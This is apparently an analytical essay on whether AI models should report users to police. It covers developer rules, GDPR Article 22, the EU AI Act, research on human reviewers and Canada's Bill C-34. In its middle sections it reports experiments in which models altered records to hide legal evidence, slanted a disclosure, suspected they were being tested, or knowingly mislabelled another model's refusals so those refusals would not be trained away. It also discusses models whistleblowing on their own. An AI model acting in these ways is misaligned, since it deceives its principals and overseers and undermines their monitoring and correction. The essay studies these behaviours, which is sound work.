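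These tests tell us mostly about the least urgent reports, since none of the scenarios involves an emergency such as a man driving to his ex-wife's house with a gun. We therefore can't tell from SnitchBench whether a model would call the police in time, or whether it would call them about someone writing a thriller.

A mistaken report to the police can also do more harm. If a model wrongly accuses a drug company, an official at the FDA reads an email and perhaps opens an inquiry. If it wrongly reports a man with a gun, officers may arrive as they did at Kenwood, and somebody could get shot. A tendency to report that would be tolerable when the model contacts a regulator is therefore more dangerous when it contacts the police.

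### What the developers allow instead

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules on AI models contacting the authorities on their own initiative. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-access models. They accept that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission after it has exhausted other options. For now, they want Claude to basically rule this out, because its judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for AI whistleblowers. They acknowledge that Claude can therefore depart from what an exemplary professional would do.

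That position is candid but uncomfortable. A conscientious accountant who found that her employer was about to poison people would feel free to do more than politely refuse.

Claude can still object, suggest an alternative, ask for permission to go further, or decline to continue. It can use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has set up. It should also point a user to emergency services if a life is at risk. Under the constitution, it should prefer "the most cautious action available" in hard cases. Lynch and colleagues nevertheless find the constitution ambiguous about Atlas, because it also treats hiding risks from the public or regulators as an illegitimate use of power, which Claude should resist as a conscientious objector.

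OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids them to pursue extra goals of their own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. If a user asks a model to help with a crime, it should refuse. ChatGPT can also direct a user in danger to a crisis line or emergency help, as it does with suicidal users.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If models obeyed or disobeyed people according to OpenAI's idea of the social good, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. This is a good reason for a model not to report a user whose politics or business practices it dislikes, but a poor reason to stay silent about a planned murder, which hardly anyone regards as a matter of OpenAI's private morality.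 A ban on reporting planned murders has to rest on the risk of error instead.

Neither rule stops a developer's own staff from making a referral, as Anthropic's did in Lee County.

### Is the ban justified?

A model often sees only part of the evidence, and the clean-water result suggests that it can misread even the part it sees. How much a report from such a model is worth depends on how much more often it reports the guilty than the innocent. If it reports real wrongdoing with probability *a* and harmless but suspicious-looking activity with probability *b*, then

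odds of guilt after a report = odds of guilt before it × *a*/*b*.

As an invented example, suppose that one suspicious set of files in 100 reveals a real crime, and that a model reports 60% of the real crimes and 10% of the harmless cases. The model is then six times as likely to report a real crime as a harmless case, so a report raises the chance of a real crime from 1% to about 6%. That would justify a phone call from someone in the compliance office but hardly a police raid. The model would have to be far better at telling the cases apart before its report alone could justify much.

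Human reviewers have this problem too. OpenAI's staff had only Van Rootselaar's text and disagreed about it, but they could argue with one another and bring in a clinician. A model can have the same opportunity only if it tells a person first, as the ban requires.

Staged evidence is a more serious danger. Every report in these tests relied on it, since the models wrote to the authorities about drug companies that did not exist. Someone who wanted investigators to search a rival's office could plant similar documents that used the rival's real name, just as criminals forge emergency requests to get data from phone companies. Given Petri's finding about leadership, the forger could make this easier by implicating the bosses, which would also remove the model's reason to ask them.

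Models might learn to spot staged evidence. In another of Lynch's scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it suspected it was being tested. But a model that has learned to suspect tests might also dismiss a real emergency as one.

Scale makes both problems worse. If ChatGPT wrongly reported one in a million of its 900 million weekly users each week, police would receive 900 false reports a week. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistake. A bank clerk who misunderstands a new form might report a customer, but a model used in a thousand banks could make that mistake in all of them on the same day.

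The argument that AI models shouldn't contact the authorities on their own because they lack legal standing is weaker. Police act on anonymous tips from people who never testify, and a tip that led them to a bomb would be just as useful if it came from software. Whistleblower laws protect human employees, and a court can't put Claude under oath, but this matters mainly later, when someone needs to question the accuser.

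Accountability matters more, because nobody can punish a model for a careless report. As with Nora's home system, this is a reason not to let a model act on its own judgement, but it is not a reason to stop a model from following a narrow escalation rule that a named person is responsible for.

### When nobody else knows

The best argument for autonomous reporting is that the model may be the only witness. An AI agent working through a company's files may find evidence of a conspiracy that no employee outside it will ever read. If the agent can raise its concern only with the conspirators, doing so may just prompt them to destroy the evidence.

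In most workplaces, a company can solve this before the model starts work by naming someone outside the chain of command whom the model may contact, such as an outside lawyer or the board's audit committee. A crooked company won't name anyone. The ban has a real drawback there, and the model's refusal to help may be the only obstacle to the wrongdoing. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the model's developer may never see the conversation either.

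In an emergency, such as when a resident tells a home assistant that her husband is breaking down the door, she could die if a rule makes the assistant ask permission before calling for help. But the assistant's owner can give permission in advance, as the shelter did for Nora. The assistant is then following an instruction when it calls, which neither developer's rule forbids. Even without such permission, it can tell the resident to call the police herself, if she can.

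That leaves dangers nobody planned for. While working on a user's computer, a coding assistant might find a plan to attack a school in an hour. It can refuse to continue and urge the user not to do it, but that may not stop him. Under the ban, the children's safety then depends on the developer's system flagging the danger and a reviewer reading the flag in time.

Whether to ban models from making these reports depends partly on how often the reports would be right. Suppose that one in 1,000 concerned a real attack that no person would otherwise catch in time, and that police could stop half of those attacks. Allowing the reports would then be worthwhile only if an attack were about 2,000 times as bad as a false report. A school massacre may well be that much worse than a wasted phone call. It is less clear that it is that much worse than an armed police visit to a harmless person, which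 could also end in death. If the proportion of real attacks were one in 20, the ban would be very hard to defend. Nobody has measured that proportion, so the ban is a reasonable precaution for current models, though better evidence could overturn it.

### A model can hide evidence without reporting anyone

A ban on autonomous reporting does not cover withholding information, so a model can comply with the ban and still hide evidence from the police, its employer or the person who reviews its work.

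Marcus, the founder with the $35,000 payment, also asked the model to alter the company's records. Lynch and colleagues counted how often models made changes that could hide legal evidence against him. Some models that never leaked anything in the AI company scenario made such changes most of the time.

| Model | Sent confidential information outside | Changed records to hide evidence |
|---|---|---|
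| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates because they refined the scenarios against some models more than others. Still, keeping quiet plainly did not make Grok 4.3 trustworthy. If police had later seized Marcus's laptop, they would have found false records.

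A duty not to deceive handles this much better. It would forbid a model from altering the records but allow it to refuse Marcus's request or decline to discuss his finances with a stranger. Nora's home system could likewise refuse to answer Paul, but it could not lie to him.

The same duty covers some reports that a narrow ban on sending messages would miss. Atlas never managed to send its own email, but it helped Jenny disguise a disclosure as an innocent question. In *Why did my model do that?*, a model polishing a company's email to an investor sometimes added a concern about the main client using the product for surveillance. The user can delete the new sentence if the model points it out, but otherwise he may send an accusation against his own company without noticing.

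However, a model needs more than a duty of honesty to decide when to speak up. An assistant that finds a plan for an attack and says nothing has not necessarily lied to anyone. It is also not always clear what the duty forbids. When an investor asked Marcus why the figure looked low, GPT-5.5 drafted a reply that listed ordinary closing costs and left out his payment. Even if every cost on the list was genuine, the reply was deceptive because it offered the list as the explanation.

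The risk is greatest when the model itself does the monitoring. Lynch and colleagues showed models conversations in which another model had refused a request on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance, and asked them to label whether it had followed its instructions. They told the models that developers would use the label "non-compliant" to train such refusals away. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the researchers reversed the consequence, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%, though the conversations and the correct answer were the same. Models from other companies showed a much smaller effect, but the researchers had chosen conversations about values that Claude models tend to defend.

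A model that screens users' messages for danger could give false labels in the same way. If it predicts that a flag would bring armed police to a frightened teenager, it might label his messages harmless, and no reviewer would see them. Lynch and colleagues found that giving the models an explicit option to decline greatly reduced the false labels, although Claude Opus 4.8 still gave false labels in 16.7% of cases. A screening model should have that option too, and a person should read the messages whenever it declines.

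## Laws that require a human decision, and whether human review works

A model that screens messages for danger also determines which messages a person will read. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts some decisions of this kind. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by software alone. The usual examples are loans and job applications, but the same test applies to a company that monitors people in the EU and reports some of them to police.

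### The parts of Article 22

Article 22 applies only when there is a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for that person or affects them "similarly significantly". Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour, health or reliability. Using software to estimate whether a user will attack someone is therefore profiling.

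Software may decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted these conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. The court held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected. That matters for police referrals because users can't object to alerts they don't know about. The court also held that a law authorising automated decisions must itself provide for human intervention and a chance to challenge the result.

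None of the exceptions covers emergencies. Another GDPR provision lets a company process personal data to protect someone's life, but it does not permit software to make the decision alone.

The rules are tighter for sensitive data, including health data. An automated decision may rest on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A prediction that someone is suicidal is very probably health data, so the most promising route is to get consent in advance, as OpenAI does with trusted contacts. Under the GDPR's preamble, automated decisions should not concern a child. The preamble isn't binding by itself, but it would count against a school that let software report pupils.

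### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and gives the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lenders chose whom to lend to.

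The German court hearing her case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU therefore held that the score was itself a decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to give the woman an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

A similar gap could arise between an AI company and the police. The company could say that officers chose to visit the user, while the officers might not know why the software flagged him.

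The ruling depends heavily on its facts, though. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, found it less clear that a credit score is a decision. It noted that the judges relied on the German court's description of lenders drawing "strongly" on the scores. Someone challenging a threat score would need similar evidence that its recipients nearly always acted on it.

A later case, the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), concerned what a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The person should be able to tell which of their data the company used and how different data would have changed the result.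 Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

A useful explanation of a threat alert would identify the messages behind it and show whether the software would still have flagged the user without, for instance, his remark about buying a gun. The company could test this by rerunning the detector without that remark. However, EU law allows countries to limit the right to an explanation in order to protect criminal investigations.

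### Calling, approving and keeping quiet

Suppose a chatbot's software evaluates a user in Lyon and calls the police on its own, and nobody at the company has read his messages. A visit from armed officers would affect him at least as much as losing a €10 phone contract. The company's best defence is that a dispatcher still decides whether to send anyone. After SCHUFA, that defence is weak if dispatchers act on nearly every alert, but stronger if they question the software's report and often send nobody. Even then, the company has given the police his private messages, and that disclosure may be a significant enough effect by itself.

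The exceptions are unlikely to help. Calling the police is not necessary to provide a chatbot, and someone planning an attack won't explicitly consent to being reported. The company would need a law that authorises automated reports and protects the people reported. EU law requires some companies to notify authorities of threats to life, but it does not clearly allow them to leave the decision to software.

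Suppose that employees must approve each alert and they approve 98% of them. Article 22 could still apply, because guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018 in effect require meaningful human review, and a token reviewer doesn't meet that requirement.

A high approval rate doesn't always prove that the review is a formality. If 98% of a detector's flags were correct, careful reviewers would approve about 98% of them. But in the example from the opening section, the detector flagged about 100,000 harmless people and only 9 attackers. Reviewers who approved 98% of those flags would not be doing their job.

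The hardest case is software that decides not to alert anyone. A user who is planning an attack has no reason to challenge that decision. His intended victim has good reason to, but the software hasn't evaluated her and may hold no data about her, so it is difficult to call this an automated decision concerning her, however badly it affects her. If she has a claim, it is more likely to come from a duty to protect than from data protection law.

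A suicidal user is a different case, because he is both the person the software evaluated and the person who may be harmed if it raises no alert. Most users have not asked a company to look out for them, so it would stretch the word "decision" too far to apply it every time the software raises no alert. But someone who has named a trusted contact has asked for that protection. If the software classifies his messages as harmless and no reviewer sees them, it has in effect rejected his request, much as a bank's software rejects a loan application. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

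Article 22 therefore does far more to prevent false alarms than missed cases, because a company can have people review every flag but not every unflagged message. Random checks would hardly help. In the same example, the detector missed one attacker among roughly 100 million users, so reading the messages of 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would have about a 0.1% chance of finding him. The company would do better to recheck users who scored just below the threshold or who resemble people it has already banned.

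### Stricter rules for police, looser rules in Britain

The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, governs police and prosecutors in the EU. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Police can't rely on consent instead, which makes sense because a suspect is rarely free to refuse.

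This covers a police force whose software ranks incoming reports and sends officers to those ranked highest. It does not stop the company and the police from relying on each other's checks. A company reviewer may approve a doubtful alert because she expects the police to check it, while the police act on it because a reviewer has approved it. Both organisations can then show that a human was involved, even though nobody has examined the case properly.

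Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers may make regulations about what that means. Most such decisions are lawful if the company tells the person about the decision and lets them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

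A British company might therefore let software report a user first and have a person review the case afterwards. The Act makes this harder by excluding significant decisions taken solely by software from the simplified legal ground it created for using personal data to respond to emergencies, prevent crime or protect vulnerable people. The company would have to rely on another ground, such as its ordinary legitimate interests, and weigh those interests against the user's rights.

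British police can postpone telling a person about an automated decision, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. A later review is acceptable when the decision is to keep someone on a watch list for another day, but it comes too late to help someone officers have already handcuffed.

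### The EU's unfinished reform

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The change would let a company use automated decisions under the contract exception even if a human could have made them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change would matter a good deal for loan decisions but very little for police referrals, because no chatbot contract requires them.

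The proposed change to Article 22 may not happen, because the national governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, seem to have dropped it early. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to the article's structure appeared to have been removed from the Council's first compromise text. The Council's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the main changes to the GDPR then under discussion, and none concerns automated decisions.

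The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The June note may not reflect that position, because the text changed in between. In June, the Council had left out a separate article on training AI with personal data, but Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the October text contains one. However, the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the October position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions no change to Article 22.

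None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and then has to negotiate with the Council, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Until they agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Designing systems that people can overrule

Whereas the GDPR regulates decisions, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

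The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a wanted man's face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

The word "separately" is essential. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 1% of false matches. If the second checker sees that the first has approved a match and simply agrees, the figure stays at 10%. Requiring two approvals also means rejecting more true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of them, again independently, the system rejects 19%.

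Many of the systems that report people to police probably fall outside these rules. The Act's high-risk list includes software that evaluates emergency calls or prioritises police dispatch, and several tools used by police or on their behalf. It does not obviously include a chatbot company's own threat detector. The two-person rule wouldn't have applied to an alert like the one at Kenwood, even in Europe, because a camera system that looks for guns recognises objects rather than identifying people. The law may therefore require human oversight of the software that sorts alerts at a police dispatch centre but not of the software that produces them.

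Even providers of the systems on the list don't have to comply until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed the original date of August 2026. The postponement is already in force, unlike the changes to the GDPR.

### Do reviewers notice the mistakes?

All these laws assume that a person reviewing a machine's output can tell when it is wrong. Ben Green (2022) questioned this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, stressing that officials were free to disagree with the software, and demanding "meaningful" human input. Comparing the policies with the research, he concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software.

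The best evidence on the other side comes from real child-welfare work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the child will be removed from home. A technical fault made it show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

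The tool influenced the workers, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score, so they could notice when a high score didn't fit a mild complaint. The study doesn't show that they caught every error, and it can't establish whether each child was in danger. Still, its evidence comes from professionals making real decisions, which makes it more persuasive than most laboratory experiments.

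More recent experiments are less encouraging. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. The half who received sound advice on all six cases scored about 85%. The other half, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases, scored about 73%. Expertise, training and access to the facts did not fully protect them from the bad advice, perhaps because a fluent explanation is harder to dismiss than a bare number.

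People can also pick up a bias from an AI that isn't visible in any single case. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. A reviewer of threat alerts could likewise find each one plausible and miss that the software flags one group's slang far more often than another's, because that pattern is visible only to someone who compares many alerts.

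The design of the task also affects how well people review. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying them for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who were sceptical of AI did better. A company that lets reviewers approve an alert with one click but requires a written justification to reject it encourages them to approve it.

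When real threats are very rare, reviewers may instead get into the habit of dismissing flags. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Finding a tool is a more clearly defined task than recognising a killer, and threat reviewers may see a real attacker far less often than once in a hundred flags. The same employee could trust the software too much in one job and too little in another.

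### What helped, and who took the blame

Together, the studies suggest that reviewers are most likely to correct a machine when they have information it lacks, know the work well, and can easily reject its output. It also helps if they form their own judgment before seeing the machine's. In two experiments by Agudo and colleagues (2024), people judged whether defendants were guilty, and wrong advice from a supposed AI misled them more if they saw it before reaching their own verdict. A threat reviewer should therefore read the conversation before she sees the software's score.

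These conditions are often missing from threat review. The reviewer usually has only the text that the software had, and she rarely learns whether the people she reported were dangerous, so she has little chance to improve. Her approval may then only determine who is blamed for a mistake, without improving the decision.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, in 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers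 poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes.

Vasquez was partly at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, which was watching a machine that nearly always works and reacting within seconds when it doesn't. A company that gives a reviewer four hundred flags a day does something similar. If the reviewer wrongly approves one, the company can discipline her and leave the workload unchanged.

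### The case for requiring review anyway

Defenders of mandatory review can answer that most of this evidence is about bad review, which already falls short of what the law requires. If companies ignore those requirements, regulators should enforce them. Scrapping mandatory review would leave people without grounds to complain when review is bad or missing.

They can also point out that imperfect review may be better than none. The doctors who received bad advice got 73% right, so they did not simply copy it. A person can also do things that software in these systems usually can't, such as phone the school, notice that a conversation is a scene from a play, or answer for the decision in court.

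This reply is convincing for police referrals that can wait an hour, but less so as a defence of laws that require human review without any check on whether it makes a difference. Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that its form of human oversight works, and that the public should then have a say. AI companies could be required to show this about their own oversight.

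A company could run such a test fairly cheaply. It could secretly add conversations known to be harmless to its reviewers' queue, along with invented ones that clearly describe a planned attack, and count the mistakes. It would have to remove the planted cases before anyone called the police. If reviewers approved reporting 40 out of 50 harmless conversations to the police, the company could hardly claim that a human was deciding, and a regulator would have good evidence that Article 22 applied.

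## Proposed rules for when AI companies contact police

Testing reviewers with planted conversations only works if somebody has decided which conversations should be reported to police. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI decided that by itself. British Columbia's premier at the time, David Eby, called it unacceptable for companies to make such decisions on their own, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. paNOW reported that he wanted the federal government to set a clear threshold for reporting that would also protect companies from privacy complaints. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law expert at the University of Calgary, thought Canada could pass a reporting law but warned in the Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

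### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), a digital safety bill, in June 2026. It covers social media and chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, if they have enough users or pose a significant risk of harm. Despite Eby's request, the bill does not require any company to report a dangerous user to police.

Under section 51, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm himself or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct him to a suitable crisis service. The service must be available at that moment and let him talk to a human. The bill treats a user who intends violence much like a suicidal one. A crisis worker might talk him out of an attack, but if he closes the chat instead, nobody else learns what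 he intends.

Section 58 requires a company to give a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, a plan that describes the criteria and processes, "if any", by which it decides whether to notify police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. The words "if any" allow a company to have none. If the company did notify police, the plan must give the number of notifications, the agencies and the circumstances. The company must also publish the plan, but without the circumstances or any other details of notifications that could prejudice a criminal investigation. It may also leave out trade secrets, and might try to stretch that exemption to cover its criteria.

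These figures would show how many users OpenAI reports, but not how many reports led police to a real danger or how many cases its reviewers considered and rejected. Van Rootselaar's account would have been among the rejected cases. Regulations could add both missing numbers to the plan.

Section 52 of the bill lets regulations prescribe further measures for users who express an intention to kill, and that wording may be broad enough to include calling the police. The law professor Michael Geist told a parliamentary committee that the bill leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to the Commission (Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*).

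McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum administrative penalty at $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Making false or misleading statements is an offence, punishable by fines of up to $20 million or 5% of revenue, according to Fasken's *Government of Canada Introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). A company could therefore be fined for lying about how many users it reported, but not for failing to report a user who kills someone.

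The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that heavy penalties and unclear duties will push AI companies to over-comply. This concern is reasonable for interrupted conversations, since a chatbot might end a conversation whenever a novelist writes a threat for a villain. It is less convincing for police reports, because the bill doesn't penalize companies for failing to contact police.

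A more serious objection is that a company can publish a bad rule and follow it. If OpenAI had published its old threshold of "credible and imminent planning" in 2025, it would have satisfied section 58 and still not reported Van Rootselaar. But publishing the threshold would at least have let threat assessors criticise it before anyone died.

The bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee on 1 December 2026, when the culture minister, Marc Miller, said he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Global News, *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*). It must pass the remaining stages in the House and then the Senate (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026).

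### Europe's duty to report

The European Union already has a compulsory rule, although it may not cover chatbots. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies to hosting services. If a hosting service learns of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned. It must also give them all the relevant information it has. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

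Article 18 doesn't require the threat to be imminent or the victim to be known, so Poddar's threat in August would have qualified. It also doesn't require a human to review the case, though Article 22 of the GDPR may. The duty to report depends on what a company knows, and the Act rules out any general obligation to monitor users. A company that scans conversations will therefore have to report more often than one that doesn't.

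The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A chatbot that keeps a user's old conversations seems to do this, and the definition doesn't require anyone else to be able to see them. But people use a chatbot mainly to get answers, so its maker can argue that storage is incidental. Article 18 more plausibly applies to saved conversations than to temporary ones the user never asked the company to keep.

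Cheon and colleagues found no company document that sets different referral criteria for different countries. A user in Lyon therefore can't tell from the companies' documents whether a chatbot company thinks Article 18 applies to his messages.

The main danger of the European rule is over-reporting, as with the US duty to report child abuse images, because a company can be fined for failing to report but not for a mistaken report made in good faith. Regulators could limit this by requiring suspicions to be based on concrete signs in the particular conversation.

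In the United States, New York requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services (Baker McKenzie), as does California. Every bill in the current wave of state proposals targets underage users, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A duty to report violent adults could instead come from the courts.

### A duty modelled on therapists

*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) proposes that courts recognise that AI companies have a narrow duty to protect, and work out its limits case by case. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four with no such rule. *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls a similar argument about therapy apps legally plausible because judge-made law already includes the duty.

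In a shorter article, Lior suggests that the duty should arise only after software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the flag. The duty could at first cover only the most serious and credible threats. To meet it, the company might restrict the account or alert the authorities or an emergency contact.

Lior argues that this duty is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because American law gives chatbot users much weaker confidentiality than it gives patients. Her description of the law is accurate, but it doesn't show that users deserve so little privacy. This part of her argument would weaken if Congress gave them more.

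Her main example also shows a problem with the trigger. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, killed himself in October 2025 after forming what his father's lawsuit describes as a romantic attachment to Google's chatbot, Gemini. The lawsuit claims that Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks and never restricted it. If no employee read those flags, a duty that begins with human review would not have applied.

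A company could thus escape the duty by employing fewer reviewers. Lior foresees that companies might monitor less to avoid learning of dangers, and expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. But a court that rejects it holds the company responsible for what it should have known, as the *Tarasoff* majority did with therapists, which makes the duty much broader than its stated trigger. It would be simpler to require companies to have a person read the most serious flags within a fixed time.

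Many threats that users type to chatbots also name no victim, as Lior acknowledges. Some courts ask only whether violence was foreseeable, while others require a closer connection between the threat and a particular person. Until courts agree on a standard, a reviewer would have to guess what the law requires.

### The case against compulsory reporting

Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions and internet providers to report child sexual abuse material. Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that chatbot companies differ because they would have to predict someone's actions from a few fragments of language. A clinician assessing a threat also considers the person's history and access to weapons. Diab expects that companies with a legal duty to report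 would do so whenever they were in doubt, which would burden police and discourage people from confiding in chatbots.

He points out that police and hospitals knew far more about Van Rootselaar than OpenAI did. Police had seized guns from her home, and their lawful owner had petitioned to get them back.

But those facts also support the best reply to Diab. OpenAI knew about the user's mall-shooting fantasies and police knew about the guns, but neither had both pieces of information. A company that lacks context can pass what it has to someone who has the rest, as long as it makes clear that the threat is unconfirmed. Its lack of context is a good reason not to treat its judgement as final, but a weaker reason not to report at all.

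Diab wants governments to negotiate voluntary agreements with AI companies and involve mental health and police experts in writing the companies' protocols. He cites the commitments Altman made to Solomon as a model. In *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, Bélisle-Pipon (2026) sees the same commitments as a way for OpenAI to avoid government oversight. Agreements can improve a protocol within weeks, whereas Bill C-34 was still in committee almost ten months after the shooting. But agreements don't bind a company that refuses to sign, and a company that signs may later withdraw.

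### Specialists between the company and the police

Some commentators suggest that companies should send worrying conversations to an independent body of trained threat assessors, who would decide what police need to see. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC, which decides whether to pass them on to police. The Digital Safety Commission in Bill C-34 would not screen conversations this way, because it would receive companies' plans and statistics rather than individual cases.

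Good screening could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the assessors received the reviewers' list from the opening section, with 8 attackers and about 1,000 harmless people, and could check for guns and past violence. If they kept 90% of the attackers on the list and cleared 95% of the harmless people, police would receive about 57 names. About one in eight would be an attacker, up from one in 126 before screening. Referring everyone left on the list would be justified if a missed attack were at least about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Without screening, it would have to be more than 120 times as bad.

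Diab objects that the screening body would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations and would still see only fragments. OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations, though, so the body would not introduce that intrusion. He is right about the fragments if the assessors see only the chat, because they would then tend to repeat the reviewers' mistakes, and it would be unrealistic to expect them to clear 95% of harmless people.

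To do better, they would need police records and perhaps medical ones. The strongest objection to the idea is that a public body would then be compiling files on about a thousand people, almost all of them harmless, because of what they typed to a chatbot. A law could reduce the harm by making the body delete the files of people it clears and barring any other use of the files. In the United States, courts might also treat the body as part of the government, as the Tenth Circuit did with the centre that receives reports of child abuse images. Sending the body a conversation would then already be a disclosure to the state.

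Screening takes time as well. If a user seems likely to attack within hours, the company should call the police directly.

### What companies keep secret

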